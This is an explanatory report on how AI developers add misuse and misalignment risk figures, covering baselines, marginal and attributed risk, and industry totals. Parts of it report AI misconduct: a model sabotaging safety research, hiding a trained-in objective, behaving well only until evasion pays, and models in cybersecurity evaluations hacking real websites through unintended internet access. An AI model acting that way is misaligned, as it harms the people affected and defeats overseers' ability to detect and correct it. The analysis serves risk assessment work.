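The factors are also rated in words, and "high × low × low" can't be calculated unless each word stands for a range of numbers. Addition is slightly more informative, because a sum can't be smaller than its largest part. Anthropic separately rates engineered misalignment as low, so the total must be at least low, whatever the pathways contribute.

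A model's risk label can change without any change in the model. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, the executive summary of its system card (the document that describes a new model and its safety tests) listed the alignment risk as "low". Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" on 25 June to match a later section. In August it rated the risk from Mythos 5 and Model 2 together as "low".

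The missing number matters a great deal for a budget, because the misalignment entry takes up a tenth of the developer's 1% limit if "low" means 0.1% and all of it if "low" means 1%. Anthropic doesn't claim to answer this in its reports. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) explains that it is called a "risk report" rather than a "safety case" because it describes the existing risk and doesn't argue that the risk meets a level set in advance. The puzzle's 0.2% is more precise than anything Anthropic has published for this threat.

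### Risk of the action and risk of the catastrophe

In the October 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Bowman and colleagues ask how likely the model is to do something harmful on its own initiative that contributes to a later catastrophe. They rate this risk as "very low, but not completely negligible" and also refer to "low levels of absolute risk". The Opus 4.6 report rates it as "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the risk for Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* links the increase partly to the model's greater skill at autonomous research and engineering.

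The scope of the verdict changes between reports. In February, the definition of sabotage included a model that altered safety research "inadvertently". The August definition narrows the threat by leaving out honest mistakes, but widens it by referring to "significantly harmful" outcomes instead of "catastrophic" ones. The models covered also vary. In the full pilot report, Anthropic (2025) applied its conclusions to Opus 4.1 but not to Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, whereas a company's budget would have to cover all of its models.

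In all these reports, the action and the catastrophe are separate events. For example, a model that corrupts a safety test makes it more likely that a later system, which should have failed the test, will cause a disaster. Estimating the risk therefore requires estimating both the chance that the model acts and how much the action increases the chance of a later catastrophe.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) prioritises forms of sabotage that could cause a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a later catastrophe, such as a proportional rise of 50% or more. Anthropic reasons in a footnote that an action which makes a catastrophe 50% more likely does about half as much expected harm as the catastrophe itself.

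Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next decade, from any developer's systems. If this year's model sabotages safety research, that chance rises by half, to 15%. The model has a 4% chance of doing this.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of sabotage | given | 4% |
| Rise in later risk if sabotage happens | 15% − 10% | 5 points |
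| Chance of sabotage followed by a catastrophe | 4% × 15% | 0.6% |
| Increase in later risk because of the model | 4% × 5 points | 0.2 points |

The last row matches the puzzle's 0.2, but it is an increase, in percentage points, over a world in which the model doesn't sabotage anything. The 0.6% includes catastrophes that would have happened anyway, including some that the sabotage may not have contributed to. The attributed risk, which counts only catastrophes that come about through the model, is between 0.2% and 0.6%. Readers of a report that gives only "0.2% risk from misalignment" can't tell which of these is meant, and might also take it for the chance of the action alone.

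The last row also depends on a guess about how risky the later world will be. If the chance of a catastrophe over the decade were 2% instead of 10%, a 50% increase would add only 1 percentage point, and the model's contribution would be 4% × 1 point, or 0.04 points. The budget entry would be one-fifth the size, even though the model's behaviour is the same. A proportional increase can't go into a budget until someone has estimated the baseline risk.

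Because of this delay, the developer also has to decide which year's budget should include the risk. A misuse entry usually covers attacks during the year, whereas this year's sabotage might contribute to a catastrophe in 2031. The developer could count the added risk in the year of the sabotage, which would let it limit the risk that each year's decisions create. If it instead counted only the catastrophes expected within the year, sabotage with slow effects would hardly appear in any budget until it was too late to prevent.

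### Automated AI research and the rate of progress

Some developers also set a threshold for AI that automates AI research, which belongs to neither the misuse nor the misalignment entry. Anterola and colleagues don't use expected harm here, as they do for cyber and biological threats, because automated research isn't tied to one way of causing harm. It could make several other risks worse, including loss of control and concentration of power. They propose a threshold on the speed of AI progress, which takes three steps:

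1. Quantify AI progress, for instance with an index of test results.
2. Work out the baseline trend in the rate of progress.
3. Check whether a new model breaks the trend.

Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year. At that rate, a model released four months after the last one should score 5 points higher, but it scores 9 points higher. That is 27 points a year, or 1.8 times the trend. If the threshold is twice the trend, the model is just below it.

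Anthropic's own threshold is met when the automation of AI research doubles the rate of progress from what it was before AI sped up the work. Identifying the cause of a speed-up may be harder than measuring it. In the August report, Mythos models were several months ahead of the trend on Anthropic's version of a public capabilities index, but Anthropic believes AI assistance didn't cause the jump. It thinks AI has accelerated its research, but by less than a doubling.

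Even crossing the threshold wouldn't show that a catastrophe was close. Anthropic calls the doubling a "potential early warning". It most fears that automated research could speed itself up, giving an effective scale-up of 1,000 to 10 billion times within a year.

The 1.8 in the example is a ratio between two speeds, so it can't be added to 0.3 percentage points or 0.2%. To turn it into a budget entry, the developer would have to estimate the chance that the pace doubles and the rise in catastrophe risk if it does. With a 20% chance of doubling and a rise of 1 percentage point, the entry would be 0.2 percentage points. The sabotage estimate uses the same two steps, and there is no more evidence for the second step here.

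The two entries can also overlap. In its February report, Anthropic measures the impact of sabotage partly by how much it would raise the likelihood of catastrophes from automated research. If a model corrupts safety tests and so contributes to an automated-research disaster, both entries would include that disaster unless the developer excludes it from one.

### Doubts about the estimates

The most basic doubt is whether testing can reveal the behaviour that matters. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that current techniques depend on finding inputs that make an AI behave catastrophically, and that there may be far too many possible inputs to search thoroughly. Even if 10,000 tests produce no dangerous action, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 0.03% per use, which would allow 300 dangerous actions over a million uses. This calculation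 also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. As thezvi points out, the model's confidence that nobody is testing it might trigger context-dependent misalignment.

Anthropic responds that the tests aren't its only evidence. Its earlier models have been widely used without showing signs of coherent dangerous goals. Its researchers have also tried to create misaligned models on purpose, and found it difficult to make the misalignment consistent or subtle. In one experiment, described in Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, they used heavy-handed training to give a model a hidden objective, then needed intensive further training to stop it from readily disclosing it. Anthropic accepts that the argument from experience only works for a new model that resembles an old one in its training and isn't far more capable.

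A model might also behave well for years because it has concluded it can't risk being caught. Anthropic considers this very unlikely at current capabilities without intermediate failures that would serve as a warning. thezvi expects tipping points, because a capable model would have no reason to attempt a strategy until it had a good chance of working. If so, the record of earlier models is weak evidence about the first one for which the strategy is worth trying. This seems the harder objection to answer, since good behavior by earlier models would look the same whether the objection was right or wrong.

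The incidents of 2026 show that misaligned actions happen and that Anthropic can miss them. During its cybersecurity evaluations, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only through a retrospective review, which followed similar events at OpenAI. thezvi therefore questions the claim that Anthropic would notice something worse.

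In its account of the incidents, Anthropic says the models' actions were misaligned but stayed "within a narrow scope", because the models never stopped trying to solve the exercises they were given. That is some evidence against hidden long-term goals. However, when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that Mythos 5 wasn't in a simulation, the model still attacked, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic's argument is therefore better evidence about the models' goals than about how much damage they might do in pursuing an ordinary task.

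The list of pathways may also be incomplete. Anthropic's August threat model concerns intentional harm, while thezvi argues that most of the harm in the OpenAI events was incidental to what the agents were trying to do. Anthropic's answers to eight scenarios it wrote itself are also weak evidence about scenarios it didn't think of. Anthropic replies that it looked for other pathways and that these eight cover what it could come up with, but any remaining pathways have no estimate.

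Reviews of the pilot report give the verdicts some support. METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and an internal Anthropic team both had access to unpublished evidence. Bowman and colleagues report that both agreed with the report's assessment of the level of risk, while doubting some of the arguments and evidence. Their agreement applies to models from the summer of 2025. For the August 2026 report, the trust that helps oversee Anthropic could have requested an external review but hadn't. thezvi, who also thinks a near-term catastrophe is unlikely, would lean towards "medium" instead of "low".

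Breaking the risk into factors helps show which of these disputes matter, though it doesn't settle them. thezvi calls the breakdown an accounting identity that is true but not obviously useful. Anthropic thinks safeguards are somewhat likely to limit the harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. thezvi disagrees, arguing that undetected misalignment is unlikely to have been dealt with. In the invented table, changing that row's unprevented fraction from 50% to 100% raises the total from 0.10% to 0.12%. Allowing a one-in-ten chance that the models can hide what they are doing raised it to 0.22%.

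## Can the two figures be added?

The two figures can be added if both measure a change from the same world. The developer's 0.3-percentage-point uplift and 0.2% absolute risk then add up to 0.5 percentage points, the amount by which the model raises the total risk of catastrophe. The absolute risk counts as a change because that risk is zero in a world without AI.

### Deriving the sum

Let m be the yearly chance of a misuse catastrophe and a the yearly chance of a misalignment catastrophe. If the two threats are independent, meaning that neither makes the other more or less likely, the chance of getting through the year without a catastrophe is (1 − m)(1 − a). The total risk is whatever remains:

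T = 1 − (1 − m)(1 − a).

Write m₀ and a₀ for the two risks in the baseline world, and m₁ and a₁ for the same risks in the world with the model. The marginal risk is the difference between the two totals. The 1s cancel, which leaves

T₁ − T₀ = (1 − m₀)(1 − a₀) − (1 − m₁)(1 − a₁).

Multiplying out the brackets gives

T₁ − T₀ = (m₁ − m₀) + (a₁ − a₀) − (m₁a₁ − m₀a₀).

The term (m₁ − m₀) is the misuse entry as developers usually report it, and (a₁ − a₀) is the equivalent for misalignment. The products at the end correct for years in which both catastrophes happen, which plain addition would count twice.

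If the baseline is a world without AI, a₀ is zero and the marginal risk is (m₁ − m₀) + a₁ − m₁a₁. Suppose the yearly misuse risk is 1.00% without AI and 1.30% with the model, and the misalignment risk is 0.20%. The correction, m₁a₁, is then 1.30% × 0.20%, or 0.0026 percentage points, and the marginal risk is 0.4974 points. The rule that Clymer and colleagues use for combining threat models gives 0.4994% for the same 0.3% and 0.2%, so a developer that mistakenly applied it to an uplift figure would still get almost the right number. It would be harder to tell, though, that the number is an increase over a world without AI and needs to be labelled in percentage points.

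Adding the two figures overstates the increase in total risk when the risks are large. If misuse risk rises from 30% to 40% and misalignment risk is 50%, the entries of 10 and 50 points add up to 60. But total risk rises by only 40 points, from 30% to 70%, because many of the years with a misalignment catastrophe would have had a misuse catastrophe too.

a₀ may not be zero for sabotage of safety research, because the model can replace a human who could have sabotaged the same work. Suppose the risk from human saboteurs is 0.03% per year and giving the work to a model removes it. If the entry covers sabotage by anyone, a₀ is 0.03%, and a model with a 0.20% risk adds only 0.17 percentage points. Not subtracting a₀ slightly overstates the risk the model adds, which is better in a safety argument than understating it.

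### One example with four answers

The calculation so far treats the developer's model as the only AI in existence. Suppose instead that other developers have released models too. Their models on their own would raise the yearly misuse risk from 1.00% to 1.25%. This model raises it to 1.30% whether or not the others exist. The yearly misalignment risk is 0.20% from this model and 0.40% from the others together. All of these numbers are invented, and they describe four possible worlds:

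| World | Misuse risk | Misalignment risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.00% | 0% | 1.000% |
| This model only | 1.30% | 0.20% | 1.497% |
| Other developers' models only | 1.25% | 0.40% | 1.645% |
| All of the models | 1.30% | 0.60% | 1.891% |

In the last row, misalignment risk builds up because each additional model could also go wrong. Williams and colleagues make this point with two models that each carry a 1% chance of a loss-of-control event, which together could double the probability. Misuse risk, however, stays at 1.30% because the example assumes that attackers use whichever model helps them most and gain nothing from the others.

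That assumption is generous. Williams and colleagues list three conditions for misuse risk to stay the same when a company weakens its safeguards to match those of an equally capable competitor. Attackers must know about the competitor's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing extra from using both models together. They call the first two conditions questionable. They call the third unlikely because models with different strengths can be more harmful in combination. If combining models raised the misuse risk in the last row to 1.40%, this model would add 0.15 percentage points of misuse risk to the others instead of 0.05. The simpler assumption is enough to show how the sums work.

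Any marginal risk is the difference between two rows of the table, so the developer has to decide which two rows it wants to compare:

| Question | Misuse | Misalignment | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much would this model add to a world with no other AI? | 1.30 − 1.00 | 0.20 − 0 | 0.50 points |
| How much does this model add to a world that has the others? | 1.30 − 1.25 | 0.60 − 0.40 | 0.25 points |
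| How much do all of the models add to a world without AI? | 1.30 − 1.00 | 0.60 − 0 | 0.89 points |
| How likely is a catastrophe of either kind, with all of the models? | 1.30 | 0.60 | 1.89% |

(The entries in the last two rows add up to 0.90 and 1.90. The correction for years with both catastrophes takes off the final 0.01.)

The two figures can be added, as the developer originally did, but the sum of 0.50 points is the effect of the release decision only if this developer is the first to build such a model. Once other models exist, cancelling the release moves the developer from the last row of the table of worlds to the row above it, and total risk falls from 1.891% to 1.645%. That reduction is about 0.25 points, half the original sum.

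Nearly all of the change between the first two answers comes from misuse, which falls from 0.30 to 0.05 points, while misalignment stays at almost exactly 0.20. So the choice of baseline also changes which threat looks more urgent. Misuse makes up 60% of the model's marginal risk compared with a world without AI, but 20% compared with a world with the other models. A developer that allocated its safety staff in proportion to the entries would divide them very differently depending on the baseline.

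Some published reports contain more than one of these answers. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, explains that Anthropic's Risk Reports assess both overall and marginal risk. In the August 2026 report, as thezvi describes it, the marginal figure is conditional on everyone else's models existing, which corresponds to the 0.25.

### A limit on total risk

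If the limit applies to total risk, the developer has to add the baseline risk to the marginal figure of 0.50 or 0.25 points before comparing it with the limit. In a world with no other AI, the total is 1.00% plus 0.50 points. With the other models present, it is 1.645% plus 0.25 points, which gives the 1.89%.

A developer may not have the baseline figure. Williams and colleagues point out that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk. But Koessler and colleagues note that where AI worsens an existing risk, nobody can define the threshold without first estimating the baseline, so even a limit on marginal risk still requires m₀.

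The opposite mistake is to enter the whole 1.30% as the model's misuse risk and compare the total with a limit on marginal risk. This counts the 1.00% risk that existed before the model as risk the model added.

### Two baselines in one sum

Most mature safety-critical industries judge risk against a stable baseline, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that AI developers' safety policies do not consistently specify whether they use a no-AI or an other-models baseline. The more entries a budget has, the more chances a developer has to mix the two baselines.

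In the example, suppose the 0.30 points of misuse risk consist of 0.20 from biological attacks and 0.10 from cyberattacks, both measured against a world without AI. Measured against a world with other developers' models, these entries are 0.03 and 0.02. The biology team compares the model with internet search and reports 0.20, while the cyber team compares it with the best model already on the market and reports 0.02. Each method is reasonable, but adding the two results to the 0.20 for misalignment gives 0.42. The model adds 0.50 points of risk to a world without AI and 0.25 points to a world with the other models, and no single baseline gives 0.42.

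The misalignment entry can also introduce a mismatch. A developer without an estimate for its own model might use a survey of experts on the chance that AI systems in general cause a loss-of-control catastrophe. In the example, the experts would answer 0.60%. Adding this to the 0.05 points of misuse uplift over other developers' models gives 0.65, which combines the misalignment risk of the whole industry with the misuse risk that one product adds.

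A developer that measures misuse against the other models and then adds the absolute 0.20% for its own misalignment risk gets the correct total, 0.25%. Mixing the two kinds of figure works here because the example assumes that the new model leaves the others' misalignment risk at 0.40%, so the absolute probability is very close to the marginal risk under either baseline.

### Taking part in a catastrophe and making the difference

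Attributed risk, unlike marginal risk, includes catastrophes that would have happened without the model, so adding them can give the wrong total even when both figures refer to the same world and year.

Attackers use the model in 5 of the 1,000 imagined versions of next year from the start of this report, and the model increases the number of versions with an attack by 3. The developer can add either figure to the misalignment risk if it measures misalignment the same way. Adding the absolute figures gives 0.5% + 0.2% = 0.7%, the chance of a catastrophe that comes about through the model. Adding the marginal figures gives 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 percentage points, the increase in total risk. The misalignment figure is 0.2 in both sums because this example has no other AI that could cause the catastrophe instead.

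Sabotage is different. In the earlier example, there was a 0.6% chance that the model would sabotage safety research and an AI catastrophe would follow, but the sabotage increased the chance of a catastrophe by only 0.2 points. A developer that adds the 0.6 to a misuse uplift of 0.3 gets 0.9, but total risk increases by only 0.5 points. A reader couldn't see the error from the final figure, because both entries are yearly percentages about catastrophes.

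The worked example in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* shows how the gap arises from individual cases. A researcher follows 100 people who lack a certain gene and 100 people who are identical except that they have it. After twelve years, five people in the first group and three in the second have liver cancer. The missing gene contributed to three of the five cancers. One of those three people would have developed cancer before the study ended anyway, through a combination of hepatitis C and alcohol, so the missing gene accounts for two extra cases. If another of the three would also have developed cancer that way, there would have been only one extra case, but the missing gene would still have contributed to three cancers.

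The researcher can find the number of extra cases by comparing the two groups, but can't find how many cases the gene contributed to without knowing what caused each one. *Causal models in epidemiology* says that the standard methods generally underestimate the share of disease an exposure contributes to, by an unknown amount. For AI misuse the difficulty is likely to be reversed, at least after an attack. Investigators might find chat logs that prove the attackers used a model, but the logs can't show whether the attackers would have succeeded without it.

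The length of the budget period also affects the count. *Causal models in epidemiology* gives the example of a workplace substance that causes asthma earlier than it would otherwise have appeared. Similarly, a model might let a group carry out in March an attack that it would otherwise have managed the following January. This adds one attack to a budget for the calendar year but none to a budget for both years, because the January attack no longer happens. If developers only ever count the first year, a model that speeds up attacks looks as bad as one that makes new attacks possible.

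### Different units

A developer that has only a relative increase from an uplift trial must multiply it by the baseline before adding it to an absolute risk figure. In the example, 30% × 1.00% gives the 0.30 percentage points.

Shares cause a similar problem, which is easier to overlook because shares look like probabilities. The epidemiological paper *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives the example of a population in which 20% of people have an exposure that doubles their risk of cancer, and a different 30% have an exposure that triples it. By the usual formula, the first exposure accounts for 16.7% of cancers and the second for 37.5%. These add up to 54.2%, but the two exposures together account for only about 44.5% of cancers.

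The increases can be added. If the risk for an unexposed person is 1, the first exposure raises the population's average by 0.2, the second raises it by 0.6, and the two together raise it by 0.8. Adding the shares gives the wrong total because each has a different denominator: 0.2 out of 1.2, 0.6 out of 1.6, and 0.8 out of 1.8. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes that shares like these can add up to more than 100%. For the model in the example, with no other AI in the world, the share is 0.30 out of 1.30, or 23%, for misuse risk and 100% for misalignment risk. These shares add up to a meaningless 123%, while the increases still add up to 0.50 points.

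The two figures must also cover the same period. Suppose the misuse team reports an uplift of 0.15 points for a six-month deployment, and the misalignment team reports 0.20% per year. The entries add up to 0.35. If the model or an equally risky successor stays in service all year, the misuse entry should be 0.30, for a sum of 0.50. If the company withdraws the model after six months without replacing it, the misalignment entry should be about 0.10, for a sum of 0.25. The correct yearly figure depends on what happens after the deployment ends, which neither team's estimate covers.

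A third mismatch is between probability and expected harm. A misalignment pathway would fit into the expected-harm formula that Anterola and colleagues use for misuse, with a baseline of zero. Expected harms are also easier to add than probabilities. As long as nobody counts the same loss twice, they add up exactly, without correcting for years in which both catastrophes happen or assuming that the threats are independent.

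Changing the unit can reverse the order of the entries, however. Suppose that an average misuse catastrophe kills 100,000 people and an average misalignment catastrophe kills a million. The model's 0.30 points of misuse risk then amount to 300 expected deaths per year, and its 0.20% misalignment risk amounts to 2,000. Misuse is 60% of the total when measured in probability but only 13% when measured in expected deaths. Either unit is legitimate, but the entries can't be added if misuse is in expected deaths and misalignment is a probability. Converting one entry into the other's unit requires an estimate of how severe each kind of catastrophe would be.

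### Adding the sums of several developers

A regulator might want to find the industry's total risk by adding up the figures that different companies report. The total can be wrong even when every company has done its own sum correctly.

If the other developers in the example were a single company, and each company measured its models alone against a world without AI, this developer would report 0.497 points and the other would report 0.645. The sum is 1.14 points, but all the models together add only 0.89. The 0.25 difference is misuse uplift that either company's models could have given attackers, and both companies have counted it.

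If each company instead measures the risk its models add to a world that already has the other company's models, this developer reports 0.246 points and the other reports 0.394. The second figure is all misalignment risk, because the other company's models give attackers nothing they couldn't already get from this developer's. The total is now 0.64 points, and neither company's budget includes the same 0.25 points.

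Williams and colleagues describe a more extreme version from liability law. A worker spends a career at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine can truthfully argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, so the five marginal contributions add up to zero even though the worker dies. Williams and colleagues report that courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five mines liable, abandoning the "but for" test when several parties contribute to a harm.

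The regulator could make the figures add up by putting the companies in order and counting what each one adds to those before it. With the other company first, the figures are 0.645 and 0.246, and with this developer first, they are 0.497 and 0.394. Both pairs add up to 0.891, but each company's share depends on its place in the order. Another method, from *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, avoids ordering the causes. It starts from "causal pies", sets of factors that together are enough to produce a disease, and gives each class of pie a weight so that the weights add up to 100%. Applying it to AI would require an estimate of which attacks depend on which combinations of models, and nobody has the data for that.

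### When a plain misalignment probability is an upper bound

A developer may know its own model's misalignment risk but not how that risk interacts with the risk from other companies' models. It can often use the absolute probability anyway, because under one condition the marginal risk can't exceed it.

Let s be the chance of a misalignment catastrophe that comes about through this model. Let o₀ be the chance of one through other developers' models if this model doesn't exist, and o₁ the same chance if it does. The probability that at least one of two events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the misalignment risk with all of the models is at most s + o₁. Without this model it is o₀. The marginal risk is therefore at most

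s + (o₁ − o₀).

If the new model doesn't raise the risk from the others, o₁ − o₀ is zero or negative, and the marginal risk is at most s. This holds whether or not the failures of different models are independent.

In the example, s is 0.20% and the other models' risk is 0.40%, with or without this model. If failures are independent, the marginal risk is 0.1992 points, so the bound is almost exact. But developers build their models with similar methods, so the failures may share a cause. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs*, which attacks the use of marginal risk to justify building dangerous systems, compares this to a row of coins in which the rest land heads if the first one does. In the extreme case, this model causes a catastrophe only in years when another model would have caused one too. The total misalignment risk is then 0.40% with or without this model, so this model's marginal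 risk is zero. The marginal risk could therefore be anywhere from zero to 0.20 points.

A reader's comment under the post shows how loose the bound can get. Suppose three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI system that could kill everyone, and a 10% chance of making that system safe. Whoever builds one first determines what happens to the world. There is a 99.2% chance that at least one developer builds such a system, so the risk of extinction is 90% of that, or 89.28%. With only two developers, it is 96% × 90%, or 86.4%, so the third adds 2.88 percentage points. Since the three are equally likely to be first, the third developer's attributed risk is a third of 89.28%, or 29.76%, about ten times its marginal risk. In most cases where its system causes the catastrophe, another developer's system would otherwise have caused one. The post's author accepted the correction to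 an earlier, simpler estimate, and replied that the simple version is more accurate when the risk is small.

When a limit applies to marginal risk, an entry that is too high is usually acceptable. If a budget stays under its limit with the plain 0.20% in it, it would also stay under with the true marginal risk, so the developer doesn't have to find out how closely its model's failures are linked to those of other models. Similarly, the 0.5% chance of an attack that uses the model is an upper bound on the 0.3 points for misuse, as long as the model doesn't make attacks without it more common. A developer could enter attributed risk for both threats and treat the 0.7% total as a ceiling on the 0.5 points of marginal risk. With other companies' models in the world, the ceiling on misuse could be very loose.

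The condition fails if the new model makes the rest of the industry more dangerous. Suppose the model's release raises the misalignment risk from other developers' models from 0.40% to 0.70%. The risk from all models together is then 0.90%, compared with 0.40% without the release. The model's marginal misalignment risk is therefore 0.50 points, two and a half times the 0.20% that the developer would naturally report. With the 0.05 points of misuse risk and the small correction, the total marginal risk is about 0.54 points instead of 0.25.

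This could happen in several ways. *marginal risk is bs* suggests that having more developers intensifies competition, which may encourage each to take more risks. A release with weak safeguards can also lead competitors to weaken theirs. Williams and colleagues found that at least six companies' safety policies refer, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors, which could allow that response. They also raise the more speculative possibility that several escaped models might exchange code and strategies and become harder to control than any one alone.

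The size of the effect is unknown, and its sign is uncertain. Another comment under the post argues that people work at AI companies because they think their marginal contribution improves the odds of a good future. If a developer's safety research reduced the others' risk from 0.40% to 0.25%, its model's marginal misalignment risk would be about 0.05 percentage points, even though the model's own risk is 0.20%. To take credit for this reduction in its budget, the developer would also have to count any increase in risk caused by the competition it adds to, and estimate both by the same method.

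Alternatively, the developer could leave such effects out. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a risk threshold might cover only harms directly caused by developing, deploying or using an AI system. That rule would exclude the extra 0.30% from other companies' models and return the misalignment entry to 0.20%. This figure would be easier to defend, but the developer could no longer claim that the budget includes all the risk its decision adds.

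## How does the choice of baseline change each figure?

Including other developers' models in the baseline cut the example model's misuse uplift from 0.30 to 0.05 percentage points, but left its misalignment risk at almost exactly 0.20. A developer can therefore shrink its risk budget by changing the baseline, without making its model safer.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls baselines without modern AI "pre-AI" and baselines that include existing models "post-AI". The existing models could include the developer's own earlier releases. Each type includes more than one possible baseline, so developers have at least four to choose from.

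### Four worlds to compare with

This section adds a few invented numbers to the running example. Suppose the yearly misuse risk was 0.90% in 2023, and would be 1.00% today even without AI because DNA synthesis has become cheaper. The developer's previous model, which the new one will replace, raised the misuse risk to 1.20% and carried a 0.15% misalignment risk. The first three rows below exclude other developers' models.

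| Baseline | Misuse risk in the baseline | Misuse entry | Misalignment risk in the baseline | Misalignment entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.00% | 0.30 points | 0% | 0.20 points |
| The world of 2023 | 0.90% | 0.40 points | 0% | 0.20 points |
| The developer's previous model | 1.20% | 0.10 points | 0.15% | 0.05 points |
| Other developers' models | 1.25% | 0.05 points | 0.40% | 0.20 points |

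A comparison with no AI measures how much risk a developer's model would add if it were the only one available. It doesn't show whether cancelling the release would make anyone safer, because attackers might use a rival's model instead. This baseline is also becoming harder to observe, because even a control group without access to chatbots will be searching an internet that AI has partly written.

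Fixing the baseline at a date avoids some of this difficulty, since there are records of what the world was like in 2023. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, credits fixed standards with consistency and clear benchmarks. It also notes that real threats change over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI. In the table, 0.10 of the 0.40 points comes from cheaper DNA synthesis, and a fixed baseline would attribute that increase to the developer.

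The error can also make the model's added risk look too small. If governments had tightened the screening of DNA orders after 2023, the risk without AI might have fallen from 0.90% to 0.70%. A model that raised it to 1.00% would add 0.30 percentage points, but the developer would report only 0.10, in effect taking credit for the screening. To avoid both errors, the developer can keep AI at its 2023 level and let everything else in the baseline change. The dated baseline is then close to a no-AI baseline again, and it is hard to estimate for the same reason, which is that nobody can observe the world it describes.

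The third option, the developer's own previous model, suits the narrow question of what an upgrade changes. Williams and colleagues give the example of the UK AI Security Institute's 2024 evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With this baseline, the figure excludes all the risk that the older model already added.

This is the only baseline in the table that lowers the misalignment entry, because replacing the old model removes its 0.15% risk. If the developer kept selling both models, either could fail, and the misalignment entry would return to 0.20. The misuse entry would stay at 0.10, because attackers would use whichever model helped them more.

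Other developers' models are the right baseline for deciding whether to release a model today. But the developer needs to know what those models can do and how well their safeguards work, and the comparison leaves out the risk that the companies have already created together.

The Frontier Model Forum contrasts "static historical standards", which developers set at a point in time such as 2023 and never adjust, with "marginal risk assessments", which consider what a model adds to what is already possible. Despite their names, both measure marginal risk, since an increase over the world of 2023 is also a marginal risk, but the baseline moves only in the second.

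Verbal descriptions of risk also depend on the choice of baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises developers and governments to identify "minimal" and "substantial" increases in risk by comparing them with appropriate base cases. The example model's increase could easily count as substantial at 0.30 points and minimal at 0.05.

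### Why one figure shrinks and the other doesn't

Suppose several models exist, and model i alone would raise the yearly misuse risk from m₀ to m₀ + uᵢ. If every attacker uses whichever model helps most and gains nothing from the rest, the misuse risk with n models is

m₀ + max(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ).

A newcomer raises this only if its uplift is larger than the largest one already there. Misalignment risk works differently. If model i has a yearly chance aᵢ of causing a catastrophe, and the models fail independently, the risk with n models is

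1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₙ).

A new source adds its own risk multiplied by the chance that none of the other sources causes a catastrophe. When the other sources' combined risk is small, that chance is close to 1, so the new source adds nearly its whole risk.

Here is what happens as developers release more copies of the example model, each with an uplift of 0.30 points and a misalignment risk of 0.20%:

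| Number of models | Misuse risk | Added by the latest model | Misalignment risk | Added by the latest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30% | 0.30 points | 0.200% | 0.200 points |
| 2 | 1.30% | 0 | 0.400% | 0.200 points |
| 5 | 1.30% | 0 | 0.996% | 0.198 points |
| 10 | 1.30% | 0 | 1.982% | 0.196 points |

The second model already adds nothing to misuse risk, while the tenth adds almost as much misalignment risk as the first.

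### How complete the substitution is

The zeros in the table depend on the three conditions that Williams and colleagues set for misuse risk to stay the same. Suppose a competitor has released an equally capable model without safeguards, but only 80% of would-be attackers know about it and only 75% of those can easily switch to it. The competitor's model is then a real option for 60% of attackers. If the developer's own unguarded model is well known and easy to use, it gives the other 40% help they would not have had, so its uplift is 0.4 × 0.30, or 0.12 points, instead of zero.

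There are good reasons for the first two percentages to be below 100. Attackers may not know which model is most dangerous, partly because information about dangerous capabilities isn't always public, so they may choose a better-known but less capable model. Switching from a model on a company's website to one with published weights can require computing power and technical skill. Williams and colleagues think switching is probably easy in most cases, so 75% may be too pessimistic.

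The third condition is that using two models together is no better than using one. A 2024 paper by Jones and colleagues describes how attackers can combine models that are each safe alone. An attacker could take the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a project to a capable, well-guarded model, and the openly harmful parts to a weaker one that refuses nothing. If the 60% of attackers who already have the competitor's model gain another 0.03 points of uplift from a second one, that adds 0.6 × 0.03, or about 0.02 points, for a total of 0.14.

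So a substitute on the market reduces misuse uplift, but not necessarily to near zero. A developer that enters zero assumes that all three conditions hold completely.

The misalignment entry can also fall if the new model replaces use of other developers' models. Suppose misalignment risk depends on how much people use a model, and half of the new model's use comes from customers who leave an equally risky rival. The rival's risk falls by 0.10 percentage points, so the new model adds a net risk of only 0.10 points. Customers switching models doesn't offset risks that arise before release, such as a model escaping during training, so the developer would still have to count those in full.

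Some harms depend directly on the number of people exposed. Williams and colleagues give the examples of bad health advice and chatbots that worsen a user's mental illness. Even if one company's safeguards against these harms are already weak, a second company that weakens its own to the same level exposes more people. Most such harms are too small individually to belong in a catastrophe budget, but a competitor's poor safeguards do not justify adding to them.

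### Adding up an industry's reports

A regulator that adds up several developers' misuse entries counts any shared uplift repeatedly if the developers measure against a world without AI, and leaves it out if they measure against each other's models. The error grows with the number of developers. If each of the ten identical models in the table comes from a different developer, the misuse entries add up to 3.00 points with the first baseline and zero with the second, when the true figure is 0.30.

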